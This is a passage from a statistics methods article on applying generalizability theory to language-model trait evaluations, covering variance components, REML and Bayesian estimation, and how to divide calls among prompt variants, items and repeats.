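| Average | 3.53 | 3.40 | 3.67 | 3.40 | 3.50 |

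Model A looks more cautious than model C, but noise would make even equally cautious models' averages differ a little. To measure the noise, the researcher compares the scores with a simple pattern in which each model and each variant has a constant effect. Under that pattern, model C would score 3.20 + 3.67 − 3.50 = 3.37 with variant 3. It scored 3.00, so the residual for that cell is −0.37.

Analysis of variance summarizes all this with mean squares. A mean square is a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom, the number of deviations that can vary independently. For the models, the researcher squares each model's distance from the overall average, adds the squares, multiplies the sum by four because each model's average comes from four scores, and divides by the two degrees of freedom, which gives 4 × (0.40² + 0.10² + 0.30²) / 2 = 0.520. The calculation for the variants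 is the same with rows and columns swapped, and the residual mean square uses the twelve residuals.

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Expected mean square | Variance component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1.040 | 2 | 0.520 | residual + 4 × models | (0.520 − 0.062) / 4 = 0.114 |
| Prompt variants | 0.147 | 3 | 0.049 | residual + 3 × variants | (0.049 − 0.062) / 3 = −0.004 |
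| Residual | 0.373 | 6 | 0.062 | residual | 0.062 |

The expected mean square is the average of a mean square over many repetitions of the study. For the models, it equals the residual variance plus four times the variance between models. Setting each observed mean square equal to its expected value and solving gives the components in the last column. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, this method of moments needs the least computation of any way to estimate the components, but it is also the crudest because it uses only simple summaries of the data.

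The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between the models. With one prompt, the coefficient is 0.114 / (0.114 + 0.062) = 0.65. Averaging over four prompts cuts the residual variance to a quarter and raises the coefficient to 0.88. The second figure is Cronbach's alpha, the usual reliability coefficient for questionnaires, with prompt variants in place of questions. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of training slides from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), states that the generalizability coefficient and alpha are identical when a design has only one facet.

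Three models are too few to estimate these figures precisely. If the effects follow normal distributions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the coefficient of 0.65 runs from 0.04 to 0.99.

### What the negative estimate means

An estimate of a variance can be negative, even though the variance itself can't, because the estimate is the difference between two noisy numbers. Even if the wording had no effect on the average score, the averages for the four variants would differ by chance. Each is the average of three scores with a residual variance of 0.062, so chance alone should give the averages a variance of about 0.062 / 3 = 0.021. Their actual variance is slightly smaller, at 0.016, so the estimate for wording comes out just below zero.

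Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring with 14,400 scores and 15 variance components, does this. The zero means the data show no shift common to all models, but a small study would often miss such a shift. *Randomization-based models for experiments* (2013) cites a result that negative estimates are likely when the true component is just above zero and the experiment has fewer than 5 treatments and 25 replicates. A study with four variants and three models is well within that range.

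A negative estimate can also have a real cause. If a wording pushes models' scores apart, scores under the same variant will resemble each other less than scores under different variants. Variant 3 seems to do this, since it has the highest scores for A and B and the lowest for C. But *Randomization-based models for experiments* warns against drawing that conclusion from a negative estimate alone, because chance so often produces one. It is best to publish the raw value along with the zero, because readers who combine many studies will get too high an average if only the negative estimates have been replaced.

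Wording can still affect scores even though the estimated variant component is zero. Variant 3 alone accounts for 55 percent of the residual sum of squares. The residual includes the interaction between models and variants, so a rewording that moves the models in different directions adds to it without changing the variant component. The residual also includes sampling noise, and without repeats the researcher can't tell whether the interaction or noise lowered model C's score. The coefficient is 0.65 either way, but more repeats would raise it only if noise were the cause.

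### Adding items and repeats

A fuller study keeps the items separate and asks every question several times. Each answer then has nine parts, an overall average and eight effects:

score = average + model + item + variant + model×item + model×variant + item×variant + model×item×variant + repeat

Every effect has its own variance component. The values in this table are invented, for a study of caution on the same 1-to-5 scale.

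| Component | What it looks like in the data | Variance | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | A is more cautious than B on most items and under most variants | 0.10 | signal |
| Items | All models are more cautious about medicines than about kitchen knives | 0.20 | error for levels |
| Prompt variants | A formal wording makes all models more cautious on all items | 0.02 | error for levels |
| Model × item | A is unusually cautious about medicines, B about money | 0.15 | error for levels and rankings |
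| Model × variant | The formal wording makes A more cautious on all items but doesn't affect B | 0.03 | error for levels and rankings |
| Item × variant | The formal wording makes all models more cautious about medicines but not about money | 0.01 | error for levels |
| Model × item × variant | The formal wording makes A more cautious, but only about medicines | 0.05 | error for levels and rankings |
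| Repeats | A gives different answers to exactly the same prompt | 0.20 | error for levels and rankings |

The spread of answers within each cell gives the variance of the repeats directly, so the three-way interaction no longer merges with it. The mean square for models now contains the model × item and model × variant interactions as well as the noise, so the estimate for models is [MS(models) − MS(model×item) − MS(model×variant) + MS(model×item×variant)] / (items × variants × repeats). We add the last mean square because the two subtractions remove it twice. An estimate that combines four noisy mean squares is also more likely to be negative than one that combines two.

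If a study uses only one prompt variant, the effects of wording can't be separated from the other effects. NCME calls this "the problem of one", after a paper by Brennan. The model × variant component is added to the model component, so error is counted as signal. Suppose a researcher runs 20 items with three repeats but only one wording, and the true components are those in the table. The analysis will attribute 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13 to the models and produce a coefficient of about 0.91. The correct value is 0.70 if the claim is meant to hold for other wordings, but the researcher couldn't detect the difference from the data.

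The hand calculation has the same weakness for items. Each score is an average over one fixed set of questions, so the 0.114 for models includes any differences in how the models respond to those particular questions. The coefficients of 0.65 and 0.88 therefore account only for changes in wording.

### Coefficients for rankings and levels

Averaging over a facet divides its component by the number of conditions in the study. For a comparison between models, only effects that move the models differently count as error:

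ranking error = model×item / items + model×variant / variants + model×item×variant / (items × variants) + repeats / (items × variants × repeats per cell)

The generalizability coefficient is the variance between models divided by the sum of that variance and the ranking error. With 20 items, four variants and three repeats, the variance components in the table give a ranking error of 0.15/20 + 0.03/4 + 0.05/80 + 0.20/240 = 0.016 and a coefficient of 0.10 / 0.116 = 0.86.

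For a claim about levels, such as whether a model scores above 3, effects shared by all the models count as well:

level error = ranking error + items / items in the study + variants / variants in the study + item×variant / (items × variants)

The dependability index uses this larger error in the same fraction. In the example, the level error is 0.032 and the index is 0.76. Most of the difference from 0.86 comes from the items, because another set of 20 questions might be harder or easier for every model to answer cautiously. For Brennan's writing test, which has a coefficient of 0.74, NCME calculates an index of 0.68.

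The index cannot exceed the coefficient, and the two are equal when the shared effects are zero, as in the hand calculation. NCME describes the generalizability coefficient as the expected squared correlation between observed scores and universe scores. A coefficient of 0.86 therefore implies a correlation of about 0.93 between the scores a study uses to rank models and the scores those models would get over the whole universe of items and wordings.

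### Restricted maximum likelihood

Most researchers estimate the variance components with software that fits a mixed model. The model treats every effect as a random draw from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and an unknown variance, and the software searches for the variances that make the observed scores most probable. The usual version, restricted maximum likelihood (REML), corrects for estimating the mean from the same data, much as the sample variance divides by n − 1 instead of n.

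Unlike the hand calculation, REML can handle tables with missing cells. That matters for language models, because refusals and unreadable answers leave gaps, as they did for the base models in Faulborn and colleagues' political test. NCME and Messing both use the function lmer in the statistical language R. The data need one row per answer, and the design above takes one line:

`score ~ (1|model) + (1|item) + (1|variant) + (1|model:item) + (1|model:variant) + (1|item:variant) + (1|model:item:variant)`

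Each bracketed term specifies one variance component, and the software adds the residual, which here is the variance of the repeats. If the paraphrases are nested within items, the researcher drops the terms for variant and model:variant.

Some factors should not be modeled as random effects. Messing treats temperature and the choice of judge as fixed effects because researchers choose a few settings deliberately instead of sampling them from a population. He calculates their spread from the estimated averages and reports it separately, as sensitivity to the researcher's choices. Researchers often choose the models in a trait study just as deliberately. Estimating a variance for them is still useful, but it describes the spread among models like those in the study.

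NCME reports that the estimation methods usually agree closely unless negative estimates occur. In the invented scores, the estimate for the variant component is negative. REML doesn't allow negative variances, so it sets this component to zero and refits the rest, which merges the variants' sum of squares with the residual. The residual drops from 0.062 to 0.058, the model component rises from 0.114 to 0.116, and the coefficients become 0.67 and 0.89. Both methods are correct and the differences are small here, but researchers should report which method they used.

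REML often estimates a variance component as exactly zero. *Degrees-of-Freedom Approximations for Conditional-Mean Inference in Random-Lot Stability Analysis* (2026) simulated how batches of a product change over time, including a component whose true variance was zero. REML estimated that variance as zero in 52 to 57 percent of the datasets and as positive in the rest, so a small positive estimate is weak evidence that an effect exists. Exact zeros are not reliable either. *Estimating Random Effects via Adjustment for Density Maximization* (2011) notes that they occur in every field and make the software pull all the group estimates to a common value. In a prompt study, every variant would then appear to have the same effect, however different their averages were.

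### Bayesian estimation

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of a variance component is before the researcher sees the data. Updating the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is afterwards. The posterior provides a range of values for each component instead of a single number, and for a component near zero, that range starts at zero.

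In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) applied this method to language models' ratings of teaching. They gave 16 models transcripts of fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons and asked them to rate the teaching on a rubric. Each model received three kinds of prompt: a plain one, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with extra details about the rubric. Hardy and Kim defined the error as the squared difference between a rating and a statistical estimate of how much the teacher's pupils had learned. They then divided the variance of this error among models, prompts, rubric items, lessons and all their interactions.

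Hardy and Kim's median estimate for the prompts' share of the variance is 2 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0 to 58 percent. For the models, the median is 7 percent and the interval runs from 2 to 18 percent. Hardy and Kim interpret the long tail for prompts as a sign of brittleness, meaning that a prompt can occasionally introduce a large error. A simpler explanation is that the analysis had only three kinds of prompt. The interval for the four rubric items is about as wide, from 1 to 62 percent, while the interval for the 16 models is much narrower. Three prompts are too few to rule out a large variance among prompts, whether or not any of them is brittle.

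With so few prompts, the prior matters too. Hardy and Kim used one that puts half its probability on standard deviations above about 1.9, although they had scaled the ratings to a standard deviation of 0.5. The long tail may therefore come partly from the prior, and rerunning the analysis with a narrower one would show how much. Their REML check gave similar point estimates, but that doesn't help to judge the interval's width.

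The three-way interaction of model, prompt and lesson has a median share of 14 percent, with an interval of 4 to 17 percent. Changing the prompt had little effect on the average error but changed which lessons a given model misjudged. A study of traits could easily find the same pattern. If it reported only the component for prompt variants, it would conclude that wording hardly matters, even though wording changes each model's answers, on different items for different models.

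The largest share, 24 percent, is a remainder that mixes the four-way interaction with noise, because each combination occurred only once. Hardy and Kim prove that no analysis can separate the two in such a design.

Bayesian estimation also gives an interval for each coefficient. Hardy and Kim calculated the generalizability coefficient and the dependability index for every draw from the posterior distribution, instead of once from the best estimates. For combinations of a lesson and a rubric item, the values were 0.66 and 0.55. The facets here are models and prompts, so 0.66 measures how consistently different models make the same errors, which is an example of reliability that comes from a shared bias.

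### When the assumptions fail

All these methods make assumptions that prompt studies often violate. The most common weakness is a small number of variants. Even if a researcher knew the average score under each of four variants exactly, the 95 percent interval for the prompt variance would run from about a third of the estimate to 14 times the estimate. With 20 variants, it would run from 0.6 to 2.1 times the estimate. More items or repeats can't narrow these intervals, because the uncertainty comes from having seen so few wordings. Messing found in simulations that the estimates have an average bias below 4 percent with three or more variants, but this only means that errors cancel out over many studies, and the estimate from a single study can still be far off.

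The analysis also assumes that the variants are exchangeable, meaning that any one could have taken the place of any other. A set of nine paraphrases and one request for a numerical rating breaks this assumption. If the model scores 3.0 under all nine paraphrases and 4.0 when asked for a rating, the standard deviation is 0.32. This overstates the effect of paraphrasing, which is zero, and understates the effect of the rating request, which is 1.0. It is better to treat the kind of prompt as a fixed effect and estimate the variance among paraphrases within each kind. When Messing simulated prompts of unequal quality, the predicted precision was off by less than 2 percent. That is reassuring for variants of the same kind, but less so for a set that mixes tasks.

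Effects may also not be additive. On a scale that ends at 5, a wording that raises most models by half a point can't raise a model that already scores 4.8 by as much. This shows up in the analysis as an interaction between models and variants, although the wording may affect every model equally if the scale had no limit. A researcher can look for this by checking whether the interaction is concentrated among models and items that score near the ends of the scale.

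Many analyses also leave out the three-way interactions, which then become part of the residual. This was harmless in Messing's study of safety ratings, where each three-way interaction he tested made up less than 2 percent of the variance. His simulations also suggest that recommendations about study design hardly change when a three-way interaction is as large as the largest two-way one. But in Hardy and Kim's data, the interaction of model, item and lesson has a median share of 19 percent, nearly five times that of the largest two-way interaction, so analysts should test these terms before dropping them.

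Finally, a variance component is an average over items, and a few items may account for most of it. The model assumes that all items are equally sensitive to wording, but ambiguous items are probably more sensitive than clear ones. When Messing simulated this, the software still estimated the average sensitivity fairly accurately, though few items may be close to that average. In his real data, judges agreed on most answers, and the disagreement came from about 6 percent of cases at the boundary between safe and unsafe. A plot of the variance for each item would show such a pattern.

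### Yes-or-no answers and rating scales

Some trait tests record only two outcomes, such as whether a language model refuses a request. If the model refuses with probability p, the variance among its repeats is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. An ordinary mixed model assumes that this variance is the same at every refusal rate, so it fits such data badly when the rate is close to 0 or 1.

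The alternative is a logistic mixed model, which works with log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so effects can add up without hitting 0 or 100 percent. But the same difference in percentage points is larger in log-odds when it is near 0 or 100 percent. A rise from 50 to 55 percent is a change of 0.2 in log-odds, while a rise from 94 to 99 percent is a change of 1.8. A variance component that consists mostly of differences near 0 or 100 percent will therefore look much larger on this scale.

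Messing fitted both models to his safety ratings, 94 percent of which were "safe", and to a second dataset in which judges compared political answers in pairs. The table gives each component as a percentage of the random variance.

| Component | Safety, probability | Safety, log-odds | Pairs, probability | Pairs, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item × judge | 44.2 | 87.0 | 37.8 | 37.5 |
| Repeats | 28.5 | 1.8 | 39.8 | 19.1 |
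| Items within a category | 17.9 | 7.2 | 16.7 | 33.0 |
| Item × prompt | 4.0 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Categories of items | 4.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Others | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.5 |

In the safety data, disagreement between judges about particular items accounts for either 44 or 87 percent of the variance, depending on the scale. This component is the largest on both scales, but repeats fall from second to fourth in the same data and from first to third in the pairwise comparisons, contrary to Messing's conclusion that the components keep their order. Someone deciding whether to run more repeats could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the scale.

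The 87 percent is not a more accurate version of the 44 percent. On the log-odds scale, the variance of the repeats is fixed by convention at π²/3, or about 3.3. If that is 1.8 percent of the total, then item × judge, at 87 percent, has a variance of about 159 and a standard deviation of nearly 13. Log-odds of 13 mean odds of more than 400,000 to one. The estimate is probably this large because many judges gave the same verdict on an item every time. Such data show only that the probability is very close to 0 or 1, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed normal distribution.

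Such extreme values are a known difficulty. *Fitting logistic multilevel models with crossed random effects* (2016) compared a likelihood method with a Bayesian approximation in simulations. The likelihood method sometimes estimated a variance as exactly zero, and the Bayesian approximation sometimes gave estimates that were far too large. The study counted any variance estimate above 2 as aberrant but acknowledged that this cutoff was subjective.

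The probability scale suits claims about how often a model refuses, because it expresses that rate directly and the formulas for the coefficients apply without conversion. Log-odds are better for comparing effects across items with very different refusal rates. On either scale, the variance shares apply only to data with a similar overall refusal rate, so a share from a test in which models nearly always refuse is a poor guide to the share in a test in which they refuse half the time.

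Five-point questionnaires raise a milder version of the problem. Averaging the answers assumes that the step from "disagree" to "neutral" is as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". Stanford AIMS Lab considers this defensible for scales with at least five roughly evenly spaced options. Otherwise it recommends a threshold model, in which cut points divide a continuous underlying quantity into the answer options. This treats a reluctance to choose "strongly agree" as a high cut point rather than as less of the trait. It's worth counting how many options the answers use before averaging them, because a five-point scale with only two points in use is effectively a yes-or-no question. Messing cites a finding that model judges use only two or three points of scales with five to seven.

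## Deciding how many prompts, items and repeats to run

Most researchers can collect only a limited number of answers from each model, and they have to divide that number among items, prompt variants and repeats. A decision study compares the possible divisions before data collection. It applies the formulas for ranking error and level error given above to variance components from a pilot or an earlier study, using the planned numbers of items, prompt variants and repeats.

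Both formulas divide the prompt and model×prompt components only by the number of prompt variants, so adding items or repeats doesn't change these terms. If the same opening sentence comes before every item, it shifts a model's average as much with 20,000 items as with 20.

### Three ways to spend 200 calls

Suppose a pilot of a caution test, scored from 1 to 5, gives these variance components (the numbers are invented): 0.10 for models, 0.30 for items, 0.04 for prompts, 0.20 for model×item, 0.06 for model×prompt, 0.02 for item×prompt, 0.08 for the three-way interaction and 0.20 for repeats. The researcher can pay for 200 calls (requests for an answer) per model. The table shows how much each source adds to the ranking error under three plans.

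| Plan | Model × item | Model × prompt | Three-way | Repeats | Ranking error | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 items, 1 prompt, 10 repeats | 0.0100 | 0.0600 | 0.0040 | 0.0010 | 0.0750 | 0.57 |
| 200 items, 1 prompt, 1 repeat | 0.0010 | 0.0600 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 | 0.0624 | 0.62 |
| 20 items, 10 prompts, 1 repeat | 0.0100 | 0.0060 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 | 0.0174 | 0.85 |

The plan with ten prompts is by far the best, although it has only 20 items. With one prompt, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.10 / 0.16 = 0.625 no matter how many items are used, and the 200-item plan is close to that limit.

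Random sampling adds the same 0.0010 under every plan, because each average includes 200 answers. One answer to each of ten prompts averages out sampling noise as well as ten answers to one prompt, and it also averages out the effect of wording. For a fixed number of calls, repeats never make an average more precise than new prompts or items would. Repeats are still necessary in the pilot to separate the three-way interaction from sampling noise, and they also help when a researcher has run out of items and acceptable wordings.

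With one repeat, the best ratio of items to prompts is the ratio of the model×item component to the model×prompt component. Here that is 0.20 to 0.06, or a little over three items per prompt. A plan with 25 items and 8 prompts fits this ratio, but its coefficient is only 0.004 higher than that of the plan with 20 items and 10 prompts, so small departures from the best ratio make little difference. Stanford AIMS Lab also describes starting from a target coefficient, such as 0.90, and looking for a design that reaches it. In this example, 40 items and 11 prompts would reach 0.90, using 440 calls per model.

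A researcher with 200 good items can do better than any plan in the table by giving each item only one of the ten prompts, so that each prompt covers 20 items, and using the same pairing for every model. The model×item term is then 0.20/200, the model×prompt term is 0.06/10, and the coefficient rises to 0.92 for the same 200 calls. But because each prompt has different items, the researcher can't tell from the data whether the prompt or the items caused a shift. This plan therefore suits a main study that follows a crossed pilot.

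### The margin on a level claim

A claim about a model's level has to use the level error, which is the larger one. Suppose a model scores 3.5 on the same test and a researcher wants to claim that it is more cautious than the midpoint of 3. With 20 items, one prompt and one repeat, the level error is 0.140. The standard error is the square root of that, 0.37, and the 95 percent margin is 1.96 standard errors, or 0.73. The interval runs from 2.77 to 4.23, which includes the midpoint, so the result doesn't support the claim. With ten prompts, the level error falls to 0.0365 and the margin to 0.37. The interval then runs from 3.13 to 3.87, which supports the claim. If the researcher instead used the same 200 calls to run 200 items with one prompt, the margin would be 0.63 and the interval would still include the midpoint.

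Many researchers would not notice the failure, because they calculate the standard error from the spread of the item scores alone. In this example, the scores of one model under one prompt have a variance of 0.80 across items. With 200 items, the usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.80/200) = 0.06 and a margin of 0.12, a fifth of the correct one. Intervals calculated this way would contain the universe score about 70 percent of the time with 20 items, 30 percent with 200, and 10 percent with 2,000. Coverage falls because adding items narrows the interval but doesn't correct the shift in the average caused by using a single prompt.

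Messing found the same pattern when he simulated studies that used one prompt, one judge and one temperature. The usual 95 percent interval contained the true average in 45 percent of the studies with 20 items and in 5 percent of those with 2,000. He made the effects of prompts, judges and temperatures similar in size to keep each one visible, so these percentages illustrate the mechanism and aren't typical values.

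### Messing's experiments

He then tested the usual interval on real data from three large experiments. The first was his study of safety labels, described earlier. Its 141 items were four models' answers to 36 hazardous requests, excluding three refusals. The requests covered 12 categories, such as hate speech and violent crime, with three requests in each. In the second experiment, judges rated 150 free-text answers on political topics from 1 to 5 for conservatism. The third used 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and needed no judge. The second and third experiments had the same crossed design as the first, except that three tested models replaced the three judges on MMLU.

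Each experiment contains 45 ways to run a study with only one prompt, one temperature and one judge or tested model. For each, Messing calculated the usual interval and a corrected one based on the variance components, then checked whether each interval contained the average over the full design (for MMLU, the average for that model).

| | Safety labels | Ideology ratings | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
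| Total calls | 50,760 | 54,000 | 72,000 |
| Width of the usual interval, relative to the corrected one | 57% | 59% | 43% |
| Usual intervals that contained the average | 80% | 49% | 93% |
| Corrected intervals that contained the average | 93% | 93% | 93% |

The 49 percent understates the problem. The usual interval allows for error from the choice of items, but the smaller studies used the same items as the full design, so their averages could not differ from the target for that reason. If prompts, judges and temperatures had made no difference, nearly all the intervals would have contained the target. However, Messing attributes the failures on safety and ideology mainly to the judges, so the table does not measure how much wording matters.

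He also projected the error of 360 possible designs for the safety test. Compared with one prompt and one judge, three prompts and three judges would cut the standard error by 49 percent but require nine times as many calls. The full design of five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would require 120 times as many calls as the simplest one and reduce the error by only another 3 percent. Beyond about 1,000 calls, adding more reduced the error very little.

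### When more prompts are a poor purchase

Prompt wording accounted for less than 5 percent of the variance in the safety labels, and its main effect accounted for 0.5 percent on MMLU. Messing concludes that prompt engineering is not the bottleneck. He projects that doubling the items in the safety test would cut the variance of the average by 38.7 percent, while five more repeats would cut it by less than 0.1 percent. For the ideology ratings, doubling the items would cut it by 39.4 percent and adding two prompts would cut it by 6.2 percent. For a similar test that already uses several prompts, adding items is the better first step.

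These results apply less widely than they seem to. In the safety and ideology experiments, the variants reworded the instructions to the judges. The tested models' answers were fixed, so the experiments can't show how much rewording the questions would have changed them. The projections also start from designs with five prompts, and going from five to seven naturally helps less than going from one to three.

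MMLU is the better test, because there the variants reworded the prompts for the tested models. But the 0.5 percent is a share of the variance in single answers, and nearly half of that variance comes from some questions being harder than others. Averaging over 200 questions divides this part by 200 and leaves the effect of the prompt whole. With the published components, the error variance of one model's score, from 200 questions and one prompt, is made up as follows, in percent of the single-answer variance:

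| Source | Single answers | Average over 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, their interactions and repeats | 97.6 | 0.49 |
| Prompt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model × prompt | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Wording therefore causes about 80 percent of the error in the final score, but only 2 percent of the variance in single answers. From the same figures, the usual interval should be 44 percent as wide as the correct one, and Messing reports 43 percent. His budget simulation on these data also fits. Once a study had used all 200 questions, more repeats of a single prompt no longer noticeably reduced the error, while spending the same money on more prompts halved it.

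Whether to add prompts or items depends on how much error each component still contributes after averaging. Doubling either one doubles the number of model calls, so it is better to double the one with the larger remaining error. In the hypothetical caution test with 20 items and one prompt, model×item contributes 0.01 and model×prompt 0.06, so prompts come first. If the model×prompt component were 0.005 instead of 0.06, the plan with 200 items and one prompt would become the better one, with a coefficient of 0.93 against 0.89 for 20 items and ten prompts.

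### How large a pilot to run

Messing recommends three sizes of pilot. To find out which variance component is largest, a researcher needs at least 30 items, two prompt variants and three repeats. With 30 items, that is 180 calls and costs less than a dollar. To get usable estimates of the components, a researcher needs at least 30 items, three variants and five repeats, or 450 calls with one judge and one temperature. To get intervals with close to 95 percent coverage, Messing adds a second judge on some of the items.

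To test this advice, he used a subset of the ideology data with 30 items and three variants to predict the error of the full study. The prediction was within 5.8 percent when judges compared answers in pairs, but 25.5 percent too low when they gave ratings, because the software had estimated some small components as zero. The subset still put the components in the right order. Because the subset was part of the data it predicted, a new pilot could be less accurate. He suggests treating such projections as accurate to within 20 to 30 percent.

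That is optimistic for the effect of wording. With three variants, the 95 percent interval for a prompt variance is, at best, about 0.25 to 40 times the estimate. More variants and fewer repeats would be better. A pilot with 30 items, seven variants and two repeats takes 420 calls, slightly fewer than his 450, and narrows the interval to between 0.4 and 4.9 times the estimate.

Having few variants also tends to make the final confidence interval too narrow. Messing reports that with three variants, a nominal 95 percent interval covers the true value only 80 to 90 percent of the time, even when all the variance components are included. The multiplier 1.96 is correct only when the variance is known, and three variants give a poor estimate of it. He recommends a parametric bootstrap, in which software generates many artificial datasets from the fitted components, analyses each one and uses the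 spread of the results to set the interval. The margins of 0.73 and 0.37 in the caution example treat the components as known, so a real study would need wider ones.

A pilot on one model is enough for a claim about that model's score level. Planning a comparison requires a pilot on several models, because the model×prompt interaction can't be estimated from one. Borrowing variance components from a different model is risky. In Messing's simulations, estimates from a low-noise model put the error of a noisier one off by 55 to 59 percent, and estimates from the noisier model were off by 127 to 154 percent for the low-noise one. But the borrowed estimates picked the wrong improvement in only 9 to 13 percent of cases, so they are more useful for choosing which improvement to make than for calculating a margin of error.

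### Comparing models on the same items

Two models should always answer the same items under the same prompts. If one student scores 50 percent on this year's exam and another scores 60 percent on last year's, the second exam may simply have been easier. If they sat the same exam, that explanation disappears. A paired comparison uses this by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and then calculating the standard error of the differences:

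variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

When the same questions are hard for both models, their scores have a larger covariance and the difference between them has a smaller error. In the caution test with 20 items and ten prompts, the margin on the difference between two models is 0.37 if they share the items and prompts and 0.53 if each model has a separate set.

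Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applied paired comparison to more than 100,000 pairs of models and split the error into two parts. Prediction noise is the variation among a model's answers to the same question. Data noise comes from which questions were sampled, and it exists even when each model always answers a given question the same way. If model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52, another 100 questions could easily reverse the order, since the number right typically varies by about five between sets.

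Averaging repeated answers reduces only prediction noise. Wang shows how much this can matter on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4% | 8% |
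| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2% | 2–4% |

The unpaired figure comes from the standard error of a proportion. For one model, that is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 164), or about 4 percent, and the threshold for a significant difference between two models is √2 × 1.96 times as large. Pairing reduces the threshold to 8 percent and needs no extra data. A true difference of 8 percent would still reach significance only about half the time, so detecting it reliably requires a smaller standard error.

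Averaging helps so much because prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model, using 500 real software problems. With one answer per problem, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, below the conventional significance threshold of 1.96. Averaging the results over five consecutive stages of training raised it to 3.5. Which noise is larger depends on temperature, however. On a test of code reasoning, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, but their total was about the same. Lowering the temperature therefore made each model's answers more repeatable without making the comparison more precise.

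These results seem to favour repeats, which were the least useful way to use calls in the 200-call example. The results differ because HumanEval has only 164 problems and the researcher can't add more. Many personality questionnaires are also fixed. Even with fixed items, the researcher can word each repeat differently, which averages out sampling noise and wording effects together. Wang lists prompt formatting as a possible source of prediction noise, although his two-part split doesn't measure it separately.

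Pairing alone doesn't remove the effect of wording, because the model×prompt interaction stays in the difference. In the caution test with one prompt, the margin on a difference between two models can't fall below 0.68, however many items and repeats the researcher adds.

Wang also warns that enough averaging makes any consistent difference statistically significant. If one model has a 60 percent chance of answering each question correctly and another has a 61 percent chance, a researcher with enough samples can be certain that they differ, although the difference may not matter. Researchers measuring a trait such as caution should therefore decide in advance how large a difference would be worth reporting. All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, so the balance between the two kinds of noise may be different for opinions or personality.

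### Published answers to "how many prompts?"

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for choosing the number of prompts. The researcher first sets a tolerance, by default an error of at most 0.01 in accuracy with 90 percent probability. One reference model then answers the test under 100 random variations of the prompt, which may change the instructions, answer symbols or spacing. The researcher draws many smaller subsets of these 100 runs and finds the smallest size at which the subset averages stay within the tolerance of the average over all 100. The researcher then uses that number of prompts for every other model. The method applies the same test to the variance of the scores.

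Lior and colleagues found that the number of prompts needed depends on the model as well as the test, which is a problem for a recipe that uses one reference model. Their reference model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a variance of 0.0002 in its MMLU scores across prompts, while DeepSeek-V3 had a variance of 0.0031. At the default tolerance, the usual formula for the error of an average gives about 6 prompts for Llama and about 84 for DeepSeek. With only 6 prompts, DeepSeek's score could be off by almost 4 percentage points. A smaller Llama model did give a safe upper limit for the larger one, but that doesn't show it would do so for other model families.

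The recipe also compares subsets with an average that includes them. The average of 99 runs will be close to the average of the same 100, even if another 100 prompts would give a different result. This problem is small when the recommended number of prompts is far below 100 but serious when it is close to 100. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), in which researchers audit their own evaluation, describes a similar fault in a rule for choosing the number of reruns. The rule looked for the number of runs after which the average stays close to the long-run average, a condition the final run always meets. With two to five runs per case, this accounted for 48 of 98 results.

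The tolerance of 0.01 suits accuracy scores, so a trait study needs its own. In the caution test, the prompt and model×prompt variances add up to 0.10, so it would take about 27 prompts to have a 90 percent chance of keeping the error from wording within 0.1 points.

*The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, shows how much work this approach can require. A language model wrote nearly all the rewordings, up to ten for each of 222 questions, for a total of 2,131 prompts per model and 36,227 answers overall. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* describes PromptEval, a method meant to reduce this work by using answers to some prompts and questions to improve the estimates for others. Lior and colleagues object that PromptEval depends on right-or-wrong scores, which limits its use for free text.

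Some researchers count how often a model gives the same answer under every wording, but this measure can't show when to stop adding prompts. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that consistency kept falling as the number of paraphrases rose from none to five. Once a model's answer to a question has changed, more paraphrases can't make it consistent again, so the measure tends to fall even if the new wordings are no more disruptive than the old ones. Estimates of prompt variance don't tend to rise or fall just because prompts are added.

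*One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) runs each data-science prompt about 100 times, which shows in detail how a model's answers to that prompt vary. Using that many repeats to measure a trait would be wasteful. In the caution test, 20 items with one prompt and 100 repeats take 2,000 calls and still give a coefficient of 0.57. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a guide to evaluating software-engineering systems, rejects fixed numbers such as 100 and recommends sampling until the estimate reaches a precision target or the money runs out. A trait study could apply this rule to prompts, giving every model the same new wordings until the interval for the least stable model is narrow enough.

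## Separating a trait from a steady response bias

Adding wordings until the interval is narrow reduces only the errors that change from one wording to the next. A model may also tend to pick high numbers, the first label or "agree" regardless of the item's content. This response bias stays in the score after averaging because it is the same across wordings.

Suppose a model's answers on a 1-to-5 scale are always a point too high. If a researcher presents "I worry about things" in ten wordings, all ten answers are a point too high, and so is their average. Repeats don't remove this bias, and neither do more items if agreement with every item indicates more of the trait.

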